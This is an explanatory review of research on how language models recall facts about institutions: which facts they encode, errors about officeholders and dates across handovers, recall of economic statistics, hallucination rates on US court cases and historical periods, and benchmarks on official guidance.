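Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the model that selected the facts to reject any that a reader could guess from the preceding text. For example, it was meant to reject the country in a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa. They also switched thinking off for the encoding questions, to leave less room for inference. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts.

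These controls help but aren't conclusive, because a language model decided which facts were guessable and a stricter pass mark excludes only inconsistent guesses. The smallest Gemma 3 model met the pass mark for only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, which is better evidence that the passages don't simply contain the answers. A stronger model could still make better use of subtle clues. A more decisive control would use passages about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, where any success would have to come from inference.

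Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the same problem with a much smaller cue. They gave 16 downloadable models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. But a first token also makes guessing easier, since someone who knows only that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris.

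To separate memory from hints, one test gave four of the models two starts for each question, the correct one and a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and seemed about equally likely to the model. If the start were only a hint, the model should continue both with equal confidence. The models were more confident after the correct start on 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This suggests they had some memory of the answer, but the margin is modest, and a wrong start changed their answers about as often as a correct one. WikiProfile's 95–98% therefore probably includes some facts that the models partly guessed.

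The experiment also shows why such memories are hard to use. Sok and colleagues had one model try 36 possible first characters without telling it which was right. Accuracy improved little because the model usually still chose its own wrong start.

### Whether the result extends beyond Wikipedia

A more traditional view is that models get rare facts wrong because they never learned them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance falls non-linearly as facts become less frequent and that models often need disproportionately more data to learn rare ones. Under the singleton theorem, errors likewise come from facts missing from the training data.

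WikiProfile is a poor test of this view because its designers chose facts that models had probably encoded. Developers tend to include Wikipedia in training data, and other websites repeat much of it. Even the least-viewed fifth of its pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article. By contrast, the name of a parish council's clerk in 1974, or the final budget of a defunct agency, may survive only in one set of minutes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their findings may not generalise.

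One reason to think this result extends to rarer facts is that the strongest models had encoded nearly as many facts from little-read pages as from popular ones. If rarity were the main obstacle to storage, the drop might have been larger. Smaller models do show a larger drop, so the point at which facts become too rare to store seems to move as models improve. But page views measure readership, and a little-read page may still have many copies online. The difference in rarity between such a page and a single set of meeting minutes is much larger than any difference within Wikipedia, and better recall cannot produce a name that was never in the training data.

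The two accounts therefore probably apply to different institutions. When a strong model makes a mistake about a national ministry or a large university, the correct fact is quite likely to be in its weights, and thinking may help the model recall it. The parish clerk's name is more likely to be missing from the weights, in which case thinking will mostly produce a more elaborate guess.

### Extracting everything a model will state

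WikiProfile tests models only on the facts its designers selected. Other researchers ask a model to list all the facts it can about a subject, then check the list.

GPTKB v1.5 is a collection of 100 million statements that researchers extracted from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They asked the model about one subject, then about the people, places and organisations named in its answer, and so on. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) compared samples of these statements with search results and found 75% of them true. Of the statements about organisations, 72.2% were true, 20.0% were false, and the rest were plausible but unconfirmed. Of those about politics, 27.3% were false.

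Accuracy did not fall as the extraction moved towards more obscure subjects, even though WikiProfile shows a large recall gap for rare facts. The tasks are different. In the extraction, the model made its own list, so it could list the facts it recalled most easily instead of having to recall a particular fact that a person asked for, such as the name of a treasurer.

Ghosh and colleagues also examined 50 statements they could not verify. In 32 of them, the model had attached a wrong detail to a real subject, often one that belonged to something related. For instance, it named William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th.

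GPTKB also shows a severe version of the reversal problem. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but GPTKB had both statements for only 16% of its marriages. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing statements, it gave the right spouse in 9 cases, gave no answer in 13, and invented an answer in the other 78. Some of the original statements may have been false, leaving no right answer to give, but at GPTKB's overall error rate this could explain only a minority of the failures.

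In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) compared 20 models in September and October 2026. They asked each model for all the facts it knew about each of 500 subjects, and collected a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents on each. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these documents support. Recall, which is defined differently in WikiProfile, is the share of the documents' statements that the model's statements cover.

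No model had both high precision and high coverage. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but covered only 8.9% of the reference statements. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage, 34.9%, but its precision was 64.0%. On a separate set of 100 organisations, GPT-5.4 had 87.6% precision and 27.1% coverage, and the documents contradicted only 3.8% of its statements.

Low coverage doesn't prove that the models lack the other facts. The models were told that less popular subjects might have only 5 or 10 facts, while the documents yielded about 110 statements per subject on average. Still, changing these numbers to encourage longer lists raised GPT-5.4's coverage only from 20.7% to 27.4%, and its precision fell. More thinking did not reliably help either. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's coverage from 17.2% to 30.6%, partly because the model left fewer subjects blank, but its precision dropped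 from 85.3% to 76.9%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that do not exist, including a "National Archive of Future Events" and a "Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency". The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 generated 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 generated 1,944 statements about 43. Llama 4 Scout described 91 of the 100. Better recall would not prevent these errors, because no facts about these things exist.

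## Answers that were true at another date

A model can recall the name of a real officeholder and still attach it to the wrong years. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, treat facts that change over time as rows in a database that records when each row was valid. A time-indexed fact about an office then has five parts. Here are two rows for an invented society:

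| Subject | Role | Holder | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkhill Society | Chair | Ruth Hale | March 2015 | June 2021 |
| Larkhill Society | Chair | Omar Dean | June 2021 | |

The empty cell means Dean still holds the post. The subject and role determine a single holder at any moment, but the holder changes over time. Official statistics are similar in that each figure is current until the next revision.

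A model can get these rows wrong in three ways. It can name a former holder as the current one, by answering "Ruth Hale" to "Who chairs the Larkhill Society?" It can name the current holder for a past year, by saying that Dean was chair in 2018. Or it can name the right person but give the wrong dates for the term, such as 2013 to 2019 for Hale. The first answer is outdated, but the other two are hallucinations, even though the person, the post and the society all exist. All three look plausible, because anyone who does a quick search will find that both people chaired the society.

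### Two names in the same weights

The obvious explanation for an outdated name is the knowledge cutoff: the model has never read about the new chair. But a model trained on text from many years may have read about both chairs and still give the old name. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. For a question $q$, it requires that

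$$P(\text{old} \mid q) > P(\text{new} \mid q) \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{new} \mid q, \text{date}) > P(\text{old} \mid q, \text{date})$$

For example, a model might give Hale a probability of 30% and Dean 20% when the question has no date, but Hale 15% and Dean 40% when it begins "As of 2023".

Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The changes cover 3,583 heads of government, 2,391 head coaches, 2,381 chairpersons, 208 chief executives and 183 heads of state. Software checked that each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days and that the handover left no long vacancy. The researchers had not finished checking a sample by hand.

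They tested four small base models that anyone can download: Qwen-2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mostly compared the probabilities each model gave to the two names, instead of having it write an answer. To exclude cases where the model lacked the newer fact, they kept a record only if the newer name got an average probability of at least about 5% per token when the question included a date. Between 28% and 66% of records passed, depending on the model.

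Conflicts were uncommon, making up 4–10% of the retained records and 2–7% of all records. Heads of state had the highest rates, up to 23.5% in Llama, compared with 3–7% for chief executives and chairpersons combined. In the three larger models, conflicts were most frequent for handovers in 2020 and 2021. A likely reason is that the training data had years of text about the old holder but little about the new one, though the researchers tested this only indirectly.

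Stating a year seems to help much more than asking for current information. Putting "In [year]:" before the question made the newer name more probable in 61–81% of the conflicts, while telling the model to give the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15–42%.

The 61–81% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had already used a date to find the conflicts. They counted a record as a conflict only if the wording "As of [year], who was…" led the model to give the newer name. The figure therefore measures how often a second way of stating the date also works.

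Across all the records, dates helped much less. Each model preferred the outdated name on 53–54% of them, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The "As of" wording reversed that preference in only 5–14% of these cases. Often the model had probably never learned the newer name. But the published rates imply that for Llama, at least 1,100 of the remaining cases had passed the 5% test, so the model may have known both names and still preferred the old one even when given the date.

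A model's probabilities are also a poor guide to what it will write. When the researchers let the models answer freely on conflict cases, the models gave the newer name only 1–15% of the time with the date prefix. Base models often continue a question without answering it, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President", so this result is weak evidence about chat assistants. Still, the 61–81% can't be taken as the share of wrong answers that a date would correct.

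Hossain and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state which questions are affected, but it hardly worked. Given one question with a conflict and one without, it ranked them correctly between 47% and 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A fixed list of risky offices wouldn't help much either, since only six of the 1,287 records that showed a conflict for at least one model did so for all four.

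### Where a year acts inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. It does this partly through attention, which draws on the activations of earlier tokens.

Activation patching tests which activations affect a model's answer. Hossain and colleagues ran a model on the dated question and saved the last token's activations at one layer. They then ran it on the undated question and replaced the last token's activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the newer name is now more likely than the older one, the saved activations contained enough information to change the answer.

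Copying activations at the most effective layer switched the preference to the newer name in 72–85% of conflicts. Copies from about the lower 60% of the layers had almost no effect, and in Llama the most effective layer was the last one. The method partly explains this pattern. A model predicts the next token from the last token's activations, so a copy made near the top transfers an answer that the dated run has almost finished computing.

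A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers averaged the change that a date makes to the activations and added that average to the activations for undated questions. The models then gave the newer name in 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% after a random change of the same size. The difference was large for the two Qwen models but only 5 to 7 percentage points for Mistral and Llama, so the strength of the evidence that a date acts in one consistent direction varies by model.

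These experiments changed only the last token, so they couldn't show how the date affects the rest of the question. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced the year's effect through the whole prompt. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion weights prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only facts that the models got right for at least two different years in which the correct answers differed. They then blocked particular tokens from drawing on the year and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

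The year affects the model's computation in two places. In the early and middle layers, the name's tokens take in information about the year, so the model's representation of Ronaldo becomes specific to 2010. When the researchers copied the name's activations from one year's prompt into another's, the first year's answer became more likely, the second year's became less likely, and answers for other years hardly changed. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. The model therefore seems to combine the year with what it has stored about that particular person.

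From the middle layers onward, the last token also draws on the year directly, and the upper layers turn this into a preference for one answer. The effects of this direct route and the route through the name are roughly additive. The route through the name contributed 64–75% of the combined effect for questions about which position a person held, and 20–46% for questions about sports teams.

Word order may therefore matter. These models process text from left to right, so the tokens of a name can draw only on a year that comes before them. If the question is "In 2018, who chaired the Larkhill Society?", the year can affect the answer by both routes. If it is "Who chaired the Larkhill Society in 2018?", the year can't affect the answer through the name. This doesn't prove that the first wording gets more correct answers. Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that begin with the year,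 and they studied how models succeed, not why they fail.

### Which years and which details go wrong

Kim, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy more directly with TDBench, a benchmark that generates questions from databases of dated facts. They ran it on eight models released between 2022 and 2024. The questions about current facts from Wikipedia covered countries, organisations and athletes. For these questions, a model had to give the answer and the month and year it became true, but it could also say it was unsure.

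On average, 56.9% of the answers were correct, but only 35.2% also had the right start date. More than a third of the correct answers therefore had a wrong or missing date, which someone checking only the name will often miss. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, 73.9% compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, but Llama did better than GPT-4o when the date also had to be right, with 56.7% compared with 48.8%.

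The gap was wider for some specialised records. On laws about same-sex couples, 83.5% of answers were correct but only 40.7% also had the right date. Many of these questions asked whether something was legal or illegal, so a model could often be right by guessing, which it can't do with a date. On questions about whether a carbon tax was in force, the figures were 48.2% and 23.1%.

Kim, Wang and colleagues also compared how accurately the models answered from memory about different periods between 1985 and 2025. For countries alone, accuracy rose gradually towards 2010. With organisations and athletes included, it was highest for 2010–2015 and fell markedly for 2020–2025. They give no separate results by period for organisations. The fall would be expected if people keep writing about an event for years, because a model's training data would then contain less about the period just before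 its cutoff. The weak period is presumably later for newer models.

A list of past holders is harder, because the model has to recall every name and every pair of dates. Dumitru, V and colleagues (2025) tested a related task in *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models*. They asked models to list, with dates, all the political positions one person had held or all the teams an athlete had played for. Their 1,655 questions had an average of 8.6 correct entries each.

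From memory, GPT-4o-mini listed 38–49% of the correct entries, depending on the prompt, and Mistral 7B listed 26–31%. Of the entries the models listed, 52–65% were correct. When given the right Wikipedia table, GPT-4o-mini listed 92–95% of the entries. It could evidently write a long list, so most of the entries it missed from memory were failures of recall.

Dumitru and colleagues found that the models tended to include well-known organisations and leave out obscure ones. Fame doesn't explain every gap, though. When asked about the Swedish politician Ulf Kristersson, a model listed two of his six positions, left out prime minister, and got the dates of his time in parliament wrong. Another question was about the positions the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after serving as defence minister. A model included justice minister, which he had been earlier, and gave dates that placed it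 afterwards.

Dumitru and colleagues scored the dates by comparing the years the model gave, $G$, with the true years, $T$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} \qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T \cup G|}$$

Overlap measures how much of the true term the answer covers. The Jaccard score also penalises extra years. For the positions and teams that GPT-4o-mini named correctly from memory, overlap averaged 55–65% and the Jaccard score 48–58%, so the model both missed years and added false ones.

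### One handover, three questions

Omar Dean replaced Ruth Hale as chair of the Larkhill Society in June 2021. Suppose two models were trained on text about both chairs. The first usually associates the post with Hale, because its training data contains six years of annual reports and press releases that call Hale the chair. The second model is newer and usually associates the post with Dean, because its training data contains much more text about him.

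The question "Who chairs the Larkhill Society?" can lead to the first error because it has no date, and each model gives its usual name. The first model gives an outdated answer, "Ruth Hale", and the second answers correctly. Adding a date, as in "As of 2023, who chairs the Larkhill Society?", may lead the first model to name Dean if it has the kind of conflict that Hossain and colleagues describe.

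The question "Who chaired the Larkhill Society in 2018?" can lead to the second error. If the year has too little effect, each model again gives its usual name, so the second model wrongly names Dean and the first correctly names Hale. But the first model would also have named Hale for 2023, so its correct answer doesn't show that it has matched Hale to 2018. To check that, a tester has to ask about years on both sides of the handover. The year 2021 is a poor choice because both people were chair during it. Niwa and colleagues left out years with more than one right answer for this reason.

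A model is prone to giving wrong start and end dates when asked, "Who has chaired the Larkhill Society since 2010, and when?" Suppose a little-known chair, Ines Moore, served from 2009 to 2015. If the model omits Moore but writes a list without gaps, it has to extend someone else's term to fill the space. It might say that Hale served from 2010 to 2021. That answer covers all seven calendar years in which Hale was chair, so the overlap is 100%, but it adds five false ones, so the Jaccard score is 7/12, or 58%. Because the list has no gaps, it also looks complete even though Moore is missing.

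### From small base models to chat assistants

The evidence on conflicts comes from base models with at most 8 billion weights. The assistants people use in late 2026 are much larger, and their developers have trained them to answer questions. Hossain and colleagues left out chat models because the extra training makes it harder to tell what a model has stored. They also warn that their rates don't estimate how often users run into the problem.

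Larger models could make this kind of error more often or less often. A conflict can arise only if a model has stored both names, and larger models store more facts. Among the four models, the one with the most retained records had the highest conflict rate, but this is only a hint because the models also differed in design and training data. However, larger models in the WikiProfile tests also recalled a greater share of what they had stored.

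Chat assistants often receive the current date in a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this works as well as putting "As of 2026" in the question. They measured which year a model treats as the present by asking it directly and by checking whether it continued phrases like "In 2021 there" with "was" or with "is" or "will". In 13 base models, the year when the past tense stopped being preferred was, on average, within about 10 months of the end of the training data.

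The researchers then tested chat-trained models with system prompts that named each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current one. Qwen3.5-9B and the largest Qwen model, which has 27 billion weights, always stated the year they had been given. Qwen3.5-9B's verb tenses matched that year only 1% of the time, and the larger model's matched it 53% of the time. The test was harsh, because a real system prompt usually gives a date not long after the model's cutoff.

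van Adrichem and colleagues didn't ask about officeholders. But a model learns the link between a society and its long-serving chair in the same way as it learns verb tenses, from patterns in its pretraining data. It is therefore plausible that an assistant can state today's date correctly and still name the chair from several years ago. Naming the year in the question itself seems the safer choice, though the evidence for it comes from the small models.

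Current assistants may make fewer of these errors if they think before answering. A model could list the society's chairs in order, with their dates, and pick the one who held the post in the year in question, as in the example of the kings of Nepal. It could also restate the question with the year first. But the gaps and wrong dates that Dumitru and colleagues found would make such a list unreliable.

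Neither thinking nor a date in the question helps if the handover happened after the model's training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in 2020 may answer "Ruth Hale", but so may a model whose training data contains conflicting answers, so you can't tell from the reply alone which problem a model has. Adding "as of 2023" to the question can help the model with conflicting data, but the older model needs to look up the answer, and even then a search may return a page that still lists Hale.

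## Error rates for court cases, official figures and historical periods

Besides lists of chairs, institutional records include court records of who wrote each opinion, official statistics that are later revised, and historians' reconstructions of offices that disappeared centuries ago. Researchers have tested how well models remember each of these, but with different models, questions and scoring rules. So comparing one study's error rate for court cases with another's for economic figures doesn't show which kind of record is harder for models to remember.

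The error rate measured for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, depends a lot on the test. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested it in English on facts from Wikidata, and 22% of its answers were false. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested it on Arabic questions selected or written to trigger errors, and it hallucinated on 41%. Most of that gap must come from the questions, the language and the grading. Comparisons within a study, such as between old and recent court cases, are more useful because the models and the scoring stay the same.

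### Economic statistics

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in the Federal Reserve Board working paper *Total Recall?*, tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered US economic statistics. They asked the June 2024 version of this Anthropic model, without search, for quarterly values of four series going back to the 1940s: gross domestic product (GDP) growth, industrial production growth, consumer price inflation and the unemployment rate.

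In early trials, the model often gave a range or no answer at all. The researchers therefore told it to give a single number even when unsure, asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. Because this rules out abstention, they measured how far off the estimates were, not how often the model hallucinated. Their measure was the root mean square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

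Here $y_t$ is the published figure for quarter $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's estimate and $n$ is the number of quarters. The result is a typical error in percentage points, with extra weight on large misses.

| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
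| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the model's unemployment figures were nearly exact. Its GDP growth figures were typically off by about one percentage point, which is a lot when the economy grows by 2 or 3% a year. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model can give a good figure with only approximate information about the period. GDP growth can jump from one quarter to the next, and the model missed many of these swings, although it tracked booms and recessions well.

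The errors for the 1950s were about three to ten times as large as those for the 2010s. This may be because less text about the 1950s exists online, but Crane and colleagues warn that the economy also fluctuated more in earlier decades. A model that had learned only a smooth trend would make larger errors about a more volatile period, even if it had learned both periods equally well.

Errors also grew towards the present, and for most of the series they roughly doubled in the year before the model's knowledge cutoff in April 2024. As with the TDBench questions, the training data may have contained less about the most recent period. When the researchers asked about quarters after the cutoff, the model still gave figures, which followed a smooth trend.

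Because of revisions, many official figures also have more than one correct value. Suppose the first estimate of a quarter's GDP growth was 2.0% and the fully revised figure is 3.0%. Crane and colleagues calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best matched the model's answers for 1980–2019. In this example, their weights give

$$\text{asked for the revised figure:}\quad 0.41 \times 2.0 + 0.59 \times 3.0 \approx 2.6$$

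$$\text{asked for the first estimate:}\quad 0.66 \times 2.0 + 0.34 \times 3.0 \approx 2.3$$

The government published neither 2.6% nor 2.3%. Specifying the version moves the answer in the right direction, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point, although the two published figures differ by a full point. A likely reason is that reporters rarely specify which version of GDP growth they are using, so the model learns both numbers for the same quarter. The weights describe an average tendency but predict individual answers poorly, with a typical error of about 1.4 points.

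The model recalled first estimates more accurately than revised figures in four of the six decades that Crane and colleagues could compare. In the 2010s, its typical error was 0.55 points for first estimates and 1.07 for revised figures. Journalists usually report the first estimate and ignore the revisions, so a model may recall the revised figures less well, even though statisticians consider them the most accurate.

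A model might also blend neighbouring periods. If growth in three successive quarters was 1%, 4% and 1%, a model that retained only their average would give 2% for the middle quarter. To test for this, the researchers told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question. They then compared its error with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus the growth that professional forecasters had expected. The surprise is useful because, if the forecasts were good, nobody could have predicted it from earlier data.

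For 1990–2024, excluding 2020, each point of surprise raised the model's estimate for the previous quarter by about 0.16 points. If forecasters expected 2% growth and the economy grew by 5%, the model's estimate for the previous quarter would be about half a point higher than without the surprise. But the relationship was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the forecast and for growth in the current and earlier quarters, and they call the evidence preliminary. The evidence that the model mixes first and revised figures is stronger.

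Crane and colleagues also tested the model on when agencies released their data. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, they asked it for the latest month of data available that day for each of 13 monthly indicators. Its answers usually placed releases at roughly the right time but could be a few days off. For example, the unemployment rate for December 2014 came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015, but the model confidently treated it as available several days earlier.

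For each of the 13 indicators, there were fewer than 7% of days on which the model mostly cited data that did not yet exist, but on 20.2% of days it made this mistake for at least one of them. If the errors were independent, an average rate of 1.7% per indicator would be enough to produce this result. By the same arithmetic, an account of a society's history that gives 13 dates, each with a 1.7% chance of being wrong, has a one-in-five chance of containing at least one false date.

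Changing the instructions mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The model often cited old data when newer data was available, and its output sometimes described this as being conservative. When the researchers told it to name the newer release if it was at least 51% sure, accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for consumer prices.

### US court cases

The evidence on court records is older. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on US federal cases. Most tasks used 5,000 cases from each of three levels: the district courts, where most federal cases begin; the courts of appeals, which review district court decisions; and the Supreme Court, which is above both.

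The 14 tasks ranged from simple facts to legal analysis. The easiest were to state whether a case existed, which court decided it, who wrote the opinion and what its citation was (the volume and page where it appears). Others were to state whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, or to provide a quotation from the opinion, a case it cited, or the year a later court overruled the case. The hardest included stating the central holding, the rule that later courts take from the case.

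For nine tasks, the researchers checked the answers against legal databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This method gives only a minimum hallucination rate, because a model can repeat a false answer. Even so, GPT-4's answers about the central holding contradicted each other in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals cases.

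Across the tasks with checkable answers, the models hallucinated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of all questions, with abstentions counted as non-hallucinations. Developers have since replaced all four models, and current models probably make fewer such errors. On Alansari and Luqman's questions, GPT-5 hallucinated 25% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. But those questions exclude law, and OpenAI's o3, released between GPT-4o and GPT-5, hallucinated on 80% of them.

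When Dahl and colleagues combined all tasks and models, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. The pattern varies between tasks, as GPT-4's error rates show. These rates come from prompts that included a few example questions and answers.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0.0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
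| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Which case does the opinion cite? | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| What is the case's citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |

The error rates for naming the court rise steeply, mainly because of how the question was designed. It included the case's citation, which names the series of volumes that published the opinion. One series contains only Supreme Court cases, so for those cases the citation revealed the answer. For the other two levels, the model had to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts. The obscurity of the cases also contributed to the increase.

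When asked for a citation, GPT-4 made fewer errors for the lower courts, perhaps partly because refusing to answer lowers the error rate. Refusals also seem to have affected its error rate for quoting appeals opinions, which was 0.1% without examples in the prompt and 63.7% with them. GPT-4 probably declined to quote most of the time until the examples led it to answer. It is very unlikely that it had memorised nearly all of those opinions and could no longer recall them once it was given examples.

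Comparing cases within the Supreme Court avoids the problem of different courts having different numbers of possible answers. Dahl and colleagues measured a case's prominence by how central it is in the network of citations between cases. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply among the top 10% of cases. Prominence does not explain why the models did relatively well on the influential appeals courts that cover New York and California but worst on the one in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

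The models made the most errors about the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and the fewest about those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. Errors about economic statistics were similarly larger for early decades and for the months just before the cutoff.

When a model named the wrong author, it often named one of the same few justices. Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean. Both men sat on the Supreme Court in the nineteenth century, so these answers look plausible for an old case.

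The researchers also asked the models when the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, PaLM 2 100% of the time, and Llama 2 3% of the time. Llama 2's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because on similar questions about dissents it often denied that a real case or judge existed.

### Historical periods

In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues published a test based on Seshat, a databank in which historians record features of past societies. It covers about 600 societies with 36,000 data points. Models of that time scored 33.6–46% accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. They did better on earlier periods than later ones, which is evidence against a simple rule that older facts are harder.

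A more recent test covers a single institution in depth. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. Some ask for the meaning of a term, such as *gongshi*, a kind of examination graduate. Others ask how the Qing dynasty's entry checks prevented cheating, or require an essay in the style of an examination candidate. Historians wrote an average of 27 marking criteria for each question, and a language model applied them:

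$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{penalties}}{\text{points available}}\right)$$

Of the 18 models tested, Qwen3-235B scored highest on the non-essay questions, with 28.1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, GPT-5.2 with thinking 14.1, and Llama 4 Scout 2.7. Omissions lower the score as well as errors, so an entirely accurate answer that covers a third of the expected points scores about 33. Qwen3's score therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong 72% of the time.

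Asking for fuller answers raised some scores considerably. When Gao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to consider what happened, why, when, where, how and who took part, its score rose from 13.0 to 26.0. The model's weights had not changed, so the lower score was partly due to how it answered.

Gao and colleagues recruited about 20 history professors and doctoral students, who scored 29.3 from memory and 60.7 with reference works. The best models scored about 34 in this comparison, slightly better than historians working from memory but far worse than historians who could look things up. The marking is imperfect. DeepSeek-R1, the model that applied the criteria, agreed fairly well with historians (an average correlation of 0.77), but a version of it was also one of the 18 models tested.

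The strongest models scored above 30 on well-documented dynasties such as the Tang, Song and Ming. All the models did worse on the Liao and Jin, which ruled northern China between the tenth and thirteenth centuries and left fewer texts. The models also struggled to reconcile conflicting records and scholarly views, and most failed to recognise that a term's meaning had changed between periods. The last problem could easily affect answers about old institutions, because an office can keep its title for centuries while its duties change.

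Alansari and Luqman tested 17 models, without search, on 827 questions in Arabic. About 240 of these count as historical because they require knowledge of people, events or facts from before 1999, which allows a comparison with the other questions. Human graders decided which answers were hallucinations, and they didn't count a wrong answer as one if the model expressed uncertainty. The hallucination rates are shares of all questions.

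Of the 17 models, 14 hallucinated more often on historical questions than overall, but by no more than 8 percentage points. GPT-5 hallucinated on 29.2% of historical questions and 25.2% of all questions, and Claude Opus 4 on 37.5% and 33.0%. The historical subject matter may not be the cause, since 151 of the historical questions also concern Arab culture. Both models hallucinated even more often on cultural questions, GPT-5 on 33.4% of them and Claude Opus 4 on 45.5%.

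These rates are high by design. Alansari and Luqman started with 1,153 questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three of the 17 models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more using the patterns that had caused errors, such as false premises, precise numbers and people with similar names. A user asking ordinary questions about history would presumably see fewer errors.

### Dates, relationships, quantities and places

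A society's entry in a reference record may give its founding date, parent body, number of members and city, and some of these facts can be much harder for a model to get right than others. Shen and colleagues compared such types of fact using FactNet, which links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to Wikipedia text. They turned 2,000 of the facts into questions for GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, and sorted the answers into correct, false and refused. Both models refused fewer than 3% of the questions. The error rates below are shares of all questions.

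In English, GPT-4o's answers were false for 34.2% of dates and other facts about time, and for 31.7% of relationships, such as who someone married. The rate was 16.5% for quantities and 12.8% for places. GPT-4o may therefore be more than twice as likely to give a false answer about when a society began as about where it is.

The number of plausible answers could explain much of the difference between dates and places. Knowing that a society is British narrows down its location considerably, but hardly narrows down its founding year. The low error rate for quantities is more surprising, given how poorly Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled GDP growth. But a quantity in Wikidata may be a single well-known number, such as a mountain's height, whereas GDP growth has a new value every quarter and several versions of each.

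Language made a large difference too. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 22.4% in English to 35.7% for a middle group of languages and 44.1% for those with the fewest resources. Qwen's rose from 27.8% to 39.2% and 48.3%. Because Shen and colleagues sampled facts by language group, some of this increase may come from more obscure subjects rather than the language of the question.

### Current official guidance

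People also ask models about rules that apply to them now, such as who can claim a benefit. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such questions. The researchers collected text from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website, and had a language model write questions and reference answers from it. The test has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits, tax and immigration. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers based the wording on posts from online forums and gave each imagined asker an age, region, income and level of education.

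The researchers tested 11 models from the Llama, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and OpenAI families. They adapted FActScore, which grades a long reply claim by claim. Their error rates are therefore calculated per claim, whereas Dahl and colleagues counted each question once.

No model family was clearly uncompetitive, but performance varied so much that Majithia and colleagues consider the variation a threat to the models' usefulness. A good average doesn't help someone whose question gets a bad answer. The models also rarely abstained and tended to give long answers. Each extra detail in a long answer could be wrong, and a reader may not notice one false condition among several true ones.

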